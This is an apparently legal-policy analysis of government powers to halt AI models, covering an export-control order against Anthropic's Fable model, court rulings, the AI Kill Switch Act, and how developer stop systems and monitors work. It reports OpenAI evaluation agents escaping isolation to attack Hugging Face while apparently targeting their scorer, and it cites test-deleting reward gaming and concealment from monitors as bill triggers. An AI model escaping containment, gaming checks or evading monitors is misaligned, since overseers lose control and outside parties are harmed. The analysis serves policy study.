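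The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to act first. Its statement doesn't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on 18 June, in one of the twelve questions in their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether models that the department had not acted against, including open-weight models, had similar abilities, and whether it had tested all of them against the same standard.

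That last question is a serious one for the government because, according to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If a capability is too dangerous for foreigners to use, it is too dangerous whichever company sells it. But two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that the concern was not only about Anthropic. Anthropic trained a new filter against the demonstrated bypass before Fable returned on 1 July, so there was something to fix, though this doesn't show how dangerous the bypass had been.

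### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sends such letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that they usually concern semiconductors, or the equipment to make them, bound for particular Chinese buyers. The June letter took the same form but was the first known to cover every foreign national.

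An is-informed letter needs a legal basis, and Lutnick cited two. The first was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that finds unknown software flaws could plausibly qualify. But the members of Congress pointed to a process in the same section that comes before the government treats a technology as emerging and includes consultation between agencies and public notice. They asked whether the department had followed it. The letter was confidential and arrived without warning, which suggests that the department had not given public notice.

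The second basis was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Danes as well, and he did not name any military-intelligence use. A defender of the letter could answer that a Chinese agency can hire someone in Toronto, but that argument has no obvious limit, since the agency could also hire someone in Chicago. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

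Even a valid reason for control applies only to exports. The regulations also count the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, a company that lets a visiting foreign engineer study controlled jet engine blueprints in Ohio has made a deemed export, even if the blueprints never leave the building.

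Suppose instead that a Canadian engineer in Ohio asks Fable to correct a program. A server runs her prompt through the model's weights and returns 40 lines of corrected code. She never sees the weights, the design of the network or its source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, applies the June letter to such an exchange and finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, took the same approach to software that customers use over the internet. The position is similar for users abroad, because Anthropic sends them only the model's answers.

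Congress seems to have shared this understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had the power Lutnick claimed.

The government has a better argument in distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. A rival can copy some of a model's ability this way without access to its weights. Anthropic has itself often accused foreign laboratories, such as China's DeepSeek, of doing this. But the Harvard essay draws a close parallel with object code, the almost unreadable form in which computers run software. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the readable source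 code that programmers write. Distillation also takes many queries, so a limit on bulk use would address it better than a ban on the engineer's single question.

Another theory, which Rozenshtein discusses, treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covers the models themselves and doesn't mention any type of answer. The table compares the possible theories.

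| Possible export | How well the rules fit | Whom a control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Best, since a copy of the weights is a working copy of the technology | Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, and almost no customers |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Arguably, if the answer is needed for a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such answers |
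| Any use of the running model | Worst, since the user receives no part of the model | Every foreign user |

An order controlling only the model's weights would have been the most defensible but the least useful, because it would have left the bypass open to the public while locking out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix it. A control on dangerous answers would have matched the danger more closely, but such a fine-grained condition works only if a filter can recognise those answers, and the two sides disputed whether Fable's filter could. Lutnick was left with the broadest theory, which has the weakest legal support.

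That theory creates a problem for the government too, because the export rules exempt software that its maker has already published. If "the model" means the weights, the argument for the exemption looks weak, since Anthropic has never published Fable's weights. But if everyone who gets an answer from Fable has received the model, as the letter implies, Anthropic had already given it to the general public before the letter arrived.

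### Sanctions law and the customer's lawsuit

Presidents seeking broader emergency powers usually turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. After the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so sanctions law seems to fit remote use of a model better than export law does.

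The Harvard essay finds IEEPA weaker still. Congress amended the law to stop presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on communications technology, concerns imports and requires agencies to identify foreign adversaries, so it is a poor basis for an order covering every country. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A president could declare a new emergency aimed at AI models, but he would have to name the foreign threat in public, and the exception for information would still apply.

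The first known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its legal-technology platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the letter and said it would also seek an order to halt enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). The company accuses the government of exceeding its authority under both the export-control statute and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

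Legion's arguments reflect how little court review Congress allowed. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual duty to invite public comment and from the court test of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger mostly has to prove that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion's position also weakened eight days after it sued, when Fable returned, because the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. There appears to be no ruling yet on whether remote use of a model is an export. Until a court or Congress settles that question, another commerce secretary could send a similar letter, and the developer who received it would have to obey or risk prosecution.

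### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's other dispute with the government, over contracts, has produced rulings that show how judges treat a hurried national-security measure against an AI company. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models on condition that they not be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without the restrictions.

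Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, in a social-media post, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Within about an hour and a half, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal papers under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets him exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Congress requires challenges under the second statute to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

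In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes mistakes that other officials could avoid. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin held that it is aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth stated that none existed, but the file contained no evidence that anyone had looked for them.

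The timing also counted against the government. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion, although the regulations gave that task to a different official. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, because the government had shown no urgency.

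The ruling also considered Michael's warning that the military would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military is running it, and that the military and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. An official can cite opacity as a reason to be cautious about all frontier models, but not as a reason to treat one company worse than its rivals.

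Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims. Citing the steel case, the company argued that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products, but she found that it had not proved this. Presidents have wide control over what the government buys. The agencies lost because they had carried out an act of retaliation, not because the president can never give such an instruction. By contrast, Hegseth's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to ban private contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, as he had ordered.

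The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, although it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

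Differences between the statutes may help explain the split. Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person" may tamper with a system, so the government need not show that a supplier is an adversary. The surviving measure is also narrower, keeping Claude out of the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling removed the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. CCIA, an association of technology companies, still criticised the appeals court in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors with less certainty.

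A government that excludes a supplier is acting as a customer, and courts give customers a good deal of freedom. The June letter was regulation, and it took the product away from other customers too. The earlier dispute with the Pentagon doesn't prove that Commerce had the same motives in June, since Commerce is a separate department and was responding to a reported bypass. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right about Anthropic. When an order contains no reasons, such remarks are some of the best evidence a judge has of why the government acted.

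### A checklist for an official

Officials tend to skip notice first in an emergency, sometimes rightly. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the affected party would lose, how likely a mistake is and how much a hearing would reduce that likelihood, and the government's interest in acting without one. An official can turn this into a rough rule. Hear the developer first if

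e × C > D

where e is the chance that a hearing would expose a mistaken order, C is the cost of a mistaken stop, and D is the harm to expect from leaving the system running in the meantime. Suppose a mistaken stop would cost $400 million and a two-day hearing would expose a mistake one time in four. The hearing is then worth $100 million, and the official should skip it only if two more days of operation would do more than $100 million of expected harm. If Sacks was right about the bypass, the harm could have been that large. If Anthropic was right, it was close to zero, and a short technical meeting might have shown this.

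The table applies the main checks to the letter of 12 June.

| Check | What an official needs before signing | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A statute that covers the act being restricted, and not only the danger | Partly met: Lutnick cited two provisions, but neither clearly covers remote use of a model |
| Findings | Written reasons, and a test that compares the system with others on sale | Not met: he gave no reasons, and the evidence Anthropic received was spoken |
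| Scope | The fewest systems and users that will remove the danger, with an exemption for people who must repair the system | Partly met: he named two models and left the others alone, but he barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's own staff |
| Notice | A chance for the developer to answer, or a written explanation of why there is no time | Disputed: Sacks described an earlier request, but the letter itself left Anthropic less than 90 minutes |
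| Review | An end date, conditions for lifting the order, a named person who decides, and a route to court | Mostly not met: Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but he set no end date or conditions for lifting the order |

Lutnick could have closed most of these gaps that evening. He could have described the bypass in a confidential annex, exempted Anthropic's employees (as he did two weeks later), and set the order to expire after 14 days unless he renewed it with written findings. He could also have limited the order to the countries that § 744.22 covers. Developers can block a whole country far more easily than they can check passports, although some users would get around it.

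Better drafting would not have given the government the authority it lacked. Anthropic accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute, and Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. A statute could also authorise the order that officials seem to have wanted in June, which would have required Anthropic to fix the bypass or suspend the model for all users, regardless of nationality.

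## Writing a shutdown power into statute

By early December 2026, Congress had not given any official the authority that the commerce secretary lacked in June. A statute that did so would have to settle more than who holds the switch. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, divides the drafter's task into four questions:

- What can someone interrupt, and how quickly?
- Who may order the stop, and over whose objection?
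- What evidence is enough to act on?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding whether that evidence exists?

The questions of what a shutdown power stops, who may use it and when are easy to answer for an escalator's emergency button. The button stops one machine, anyone present may press it, and anyone can see when a passenger's clothes have caught in the steps. People can still fail to use it. On 27 February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a trapped man for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

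Outsiders usually cannot see the danger in a frontier model. Only the company can shut the model down, and it also knows most about whether it should. A statute has to make up for outsiders' lack of information and control. It also needs rules on review, on how long a shutdown may last and on who pays for a mistaken one.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez looked for provisions for halting AI systems in forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company safety policies. He counted only binding provisions that gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt.

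Only seven instruments qualify: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Just three (the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's) apply to a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. In California, for example, a developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

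Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one would raise the share from 18% to 25%. Perez also leaves out export law, which produced the June withdrawal, and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas law that requires officials to suspend or restrict unsafe driverless vehicles. The survey therefore shows that AI laws rarely provide for a stop, but governments can also use powers that legislatures wrote for other purposes.

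### Stopping powers in Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", a term the Act never defines. No public authority may use this control. A company that uses such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. The company must judge this itself, usually without being able to inspect the model. Both duties are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027 or later.

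If national authorities in the EU evaluate an AI system and find that it breaks the rules, they can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the EU's AI Office to a concrete risk, but only the Commission can compel access to the model.

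Article 60 of Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Officials need not prove that the recipient broke a rule. Among the instruments that Perez surveyed, only a transitional clause in Vietnam's law can also be triggered without proof of a breach.

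The responsible Korean minister may only recommend that developers build in a shutdown function, so an official could order a shutdown that the company has no means to carry out. The law also doesn't name an agency to act first, so several might wait for one another. Because the trigger is limited to physical harm, the shutdown power would not cover an agent that steals money or data.

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts.

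### The AI Kill Switch Act

Perez identifies H.R. 9917 as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices.
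- It makes that technology available to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill could not have applied to Fable before January 2027, but if it means a company's AI technology in general, the bill could have covered Fable from its first day. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to settle the question. A developer that only publishes its weights probably falls outside the bill, and could not shut down copies run by others anyway.

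The department would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The reports would be exempt from public-records laws.

The emergency power would let the Secretary, on determining that a covered incident "has occurred", order the company to take action proportionate to it. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department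 would have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
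- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These triggers vary greatly in severity. An accident that kills nine people does not meet the second, but a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished arguably meets the fourth, because it has pursued an unintended goal. The requirement of proportionate action should prevent a shutdown over a deleted test, but the Secretary could still choose which of a huge number of minor incidents to act on, and therefore which companies to act against. The concealment trigger has a different problem, because somebody would have to establish what the model intended.

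The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower because it requires that an incident has already happened. It would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, since officials were worried about what someone might do with a bypass. The bill directs the department to consider graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. But that clause covers what companies must be able to do, not what the Secretary may order.

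The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order. The larger fine is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model could pay it and still profit. But the department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, and executives who defied that order could be held in contempt.

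### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own. They broke out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, whom Perez cites, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that scored their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

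Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act had been law, and the Secretary wanted to order OpenAI to suspend the models involved.

OpenAI's lawyers could first argue that the bill covers only systems offered to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads it this way and notes that the break-in involved an unreleased model. The government could answer that this condition applies to the company, not to the model in the incident. OpenAI sells access to other expensive models, and a "covered technology" only has to meet the training-cost test. It could also matter which models were involved and when they were released. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the incident involved two of OpenAI's most advanced models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identified the escaped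 model as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling to the public when it disclosed the break-in.

The test exemption is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing "in a controlled environment". Hugging Face's servers were not part of that environment, so the agents had left the test by the time they reached those servers. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that an evaluation remains structured testing even when it goes badly wrong.

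Even if the government won that point, it would still have to show one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody has reported deaths or $100 million in damage. The agents tried to evade the automated scorer, but a program that grades a test may not count as a monitor. The pursuit of an unintended goal fits best, but OpenAI could reply that it intended the models to hack, though not to hack that victim, because the evaluation's instructions were to "pursue advanced exploitation".

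Even if the government had clearly won, an order would have come too late to prevent the break-in, though it could have stopped further tests. During the attack, nobody knew whose agents they were, so the Secretary would not have known whom to order. OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report the incident after learning of it.

The sponsors presented the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. That may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly. A drafter could fix the main gap by ending the test exemption as soon as a system affects a person or computer outside the test, and by covering models a company uses only internally. The reporting deadline should also be much shorter. From January 2027, New York's law on frontier models will require reports within 72 hours.

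### How much evidence to require

The evidence needed for a stop should depend on what the stop costs. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, A the harm that a stop would avert if it is, and C the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile if q × A > C, which means that the probability must exceed

q* = C / A

Suppose that stopping a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that the danger, if real, would cause $2 billion of harm. A stop of 3 days costs $60 million and is worthwhile if the probability is above 3%. A stop of 30 days requires 30%, and one of 90 days requires 90%. The evidence available on the first evening can therefore justify a short stop and still be far too weak for a long one. American courts in civil cases usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. With these figures, that standard suits a stop of about 50 days. (If a longer stop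 also averts more harm, the threshold rises more slowly.)

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that sets a much higher threshold. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says this would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

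A company that lost two products after a letter without reasons would understandably want a court as a safeguard. But the draft would apply the same demanding test to a three-day pause as to a permanent ban. The word "imminent" also fits some dangers badly. A model may help someone design a pathogen months before anyone falls ill, and stopping the model once the catastrophe is imminent may prevent little of the harm.

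*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would make it easier for the government to act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest controls before release, because a developer would need approval for each advanced model. The government could then keep a model off the market without having to prove anything.

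Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties. That liability rule could have helped Hugging Face. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

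| Law or proposal | Who can stop or block a system | What they need first | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority | An evaluation that finds a breach or a risk | Law, but the main duties start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A judgment that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Law |
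| Korea, article 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Law |
| Vietnam, article 12 | State authorities | A serious incident | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | In a House committee |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Nothing before release, since the developer needs approval | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | New Commerce regulator | A judgment that the model is dangerous | House bill; Trahan published a summary of the revision on 19 November |
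| SAFE AI Act | New Commerce regulator | A judgment that the model is dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked draft |

None of the American proposals was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described plans for a similar bill in the Senate, but senators expected no progress there. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass his bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. His chances may improve then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House.

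### Who should hold the power

The legal scholars Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified.

Lieu and Moran's bill names the official who could order a shutdown and two others to consult. It is less clear about what the order would shut off, because it defines an AI system broadly enough to include any software that works autonomously by using AI. An order against a model might reach a hospital's scheduling program that runs on it. The department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for an actual order. Klaassen and Frazier's strongest complaint is about when a stop is justified, because the bill's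 triggers come too late for some dangers and are broad enough to cover minor misconduct.

Other critics object to the switch itself. An article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The comparison is weak for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can already switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, and the bill doesn't give the government a key. The comparison would be stronger if Congress required remote switches in chips or in customers' equipment, because a hacker could use them to shut down many systems at once.

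The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. In that case, a legally required switch helps only if the AI cannot reach it. The bill leaves the switch's placement to the department's rules.

Lieu and Moran mostly defend the need for a switch rather than the wording of their bill. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that Lieu called the bill "urgent, common sense legislation" for an AI that has escaped its guardrails. Moran wants AI to keep advancing, and in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* he describes stewardship as making sure people can still control what they build. Klaassen and Frazier could accept all of this and still ask when the Secretary may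 use the power.

Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) gives the main argument, that a British switch would not protect the country from American systems. That is a reason not to rely on a domestic switch alone, but it is a weaker argument in the United States, where several leading developers are based.

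Who holds the power also matters, because each candidate has different strengths and weaknesses. CISA has expertise in computer intrusions but less in biology. The Commerce Department runs the government's model-testing centre, but it also promotes American industry, and its secretary signed the June letter. Judges are more independent of the president, but they need time to reach a decision and have few technical staff.

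The president can fire a cabinet secretary at will, so an administration could use a secretary's shutdown power to punish a company that criticizes it. A federal judge has already found that the administration retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a technical body to certify in writing that the evidence meets the statute's trigger before the Secretary can sign an order.

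That body would need information from someone other than the developer. In almost every instrument Perez studied, the information that can lead to a stop comes from the company the government wants to stop. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

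Hospitals, banks and victims of an attack often notice trouble first, as Hugging Face did. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony, but it requires only covered companies to report. Perez proposes stronger rights for organisations that use high-risk systems in the EU. These organisations would report a serious incident to the authorities and the developer at the same time. If they provided credible evidence, the authorities would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a set date.

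### Review, time limits and mistaken stops

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received a shutdown order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The model would stay off in the meantime. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The bill gives customers no right to petition, although a customer brought the first known lawsuit over the June letter.

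The bill also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. Perez would require both, and an order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. In the $2 billion example, Congress might allow 3 days on the Secretary's signature and up to 30 days with written findings from the technical body. Anything longer would need a judge's approval. A judge's higher standard of proof makes more sense by then, because the stop has become expensive and investigators have had time to gather evidence.

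The bill doesn't provide for compensation, and a developer whose safe model was shut down would probably not get any under existing law. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes most decisions that involve official discretion. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on building was not automatically a taking. A mistaken one-week stop in the example would leave the developer and its users with $140 million in losses.

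If the government can stop an AI system without compensating its developer, officials have little reason to consider what the stop costs, and developers have a reason to report less. The United States pays farmers the market value of animals it destroys to contain a disease, which makes it less costly for them to report a sick herd. Paying for every AI stop would go too far, because taxpayers would compensate developers of dangerous systems. Congress could instead compensate developers for proven losses when a reviewer finds that the evidence available at the time of the order did not meet the legal standard for a stop. The reviewer should not judge the order in hindsight, because if officials rightly order short stops whenever the risk is 10%, about nine in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary.

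A company that obeys a shutdown order also needs protection from customers, who may sue it for breaking a promise to keep their service running. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't provide this, so customers could sue a developer for obeying an order even though refusing could bring a fine of $20 million a day.

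## Carrying out a stop on a running system

A shutdown order may name a single AI system, but several companies often run different parts of it. In an AI agent, the model only produces text. A separate program acts on that text, using passwords and digital keys to reach email accounts, databases and payment services. Perez points out that this program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures such as closing an account will stop it, whatever the model writes.

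The table shows where an order could take effect. The times are rough estimates.

| Place | Who must act | How fast | What else stops | What the stop misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | Seconds to hours | Every product built on the model | Actions already under way, and copies held elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the computers | Minutes, once it knows which customer to cut off | The customer's other services on the same account | Computers the customer owns or rents elsewhere |
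| Agent's accounts and permissions | The organisation using the agent, or the service that issued the key | Seconds to about an hour | Other programs that use the same key | Forgotten accounts, and completed actions |
| App stores and networks | Store owners and internet providers | Hours to days | Unrelated websites that share a blocked address | Installed apps, and users who get around the block |
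| Chips | The chip maker or a licensing authority | Not yet possible | Everything else running on the chip | Chips without the mechanism |

### The developer's servers

A model whose weights have never left the company is simplest to stop at the developer's servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June. Customers can also use some models through cloud companies such as Amazon, so the developer has to cut off that access too. Every product built on the model then fails at the same time, unless its maker has a substitute ready.

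Developers can stop their own research jobs much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the servers check whether the job still has permission and refuse if it doesn't. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary record of earlier permissions. If Control Room itself fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers.

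OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, also includes the 35-second halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Another measure stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

This is good evidence that a developer can build a fast stop into its own systems. It is weaker evidence that a developer can quickly stop a public service, because Control Room covers only research jobs. OpenAI says it can already take its public services offline by other means.

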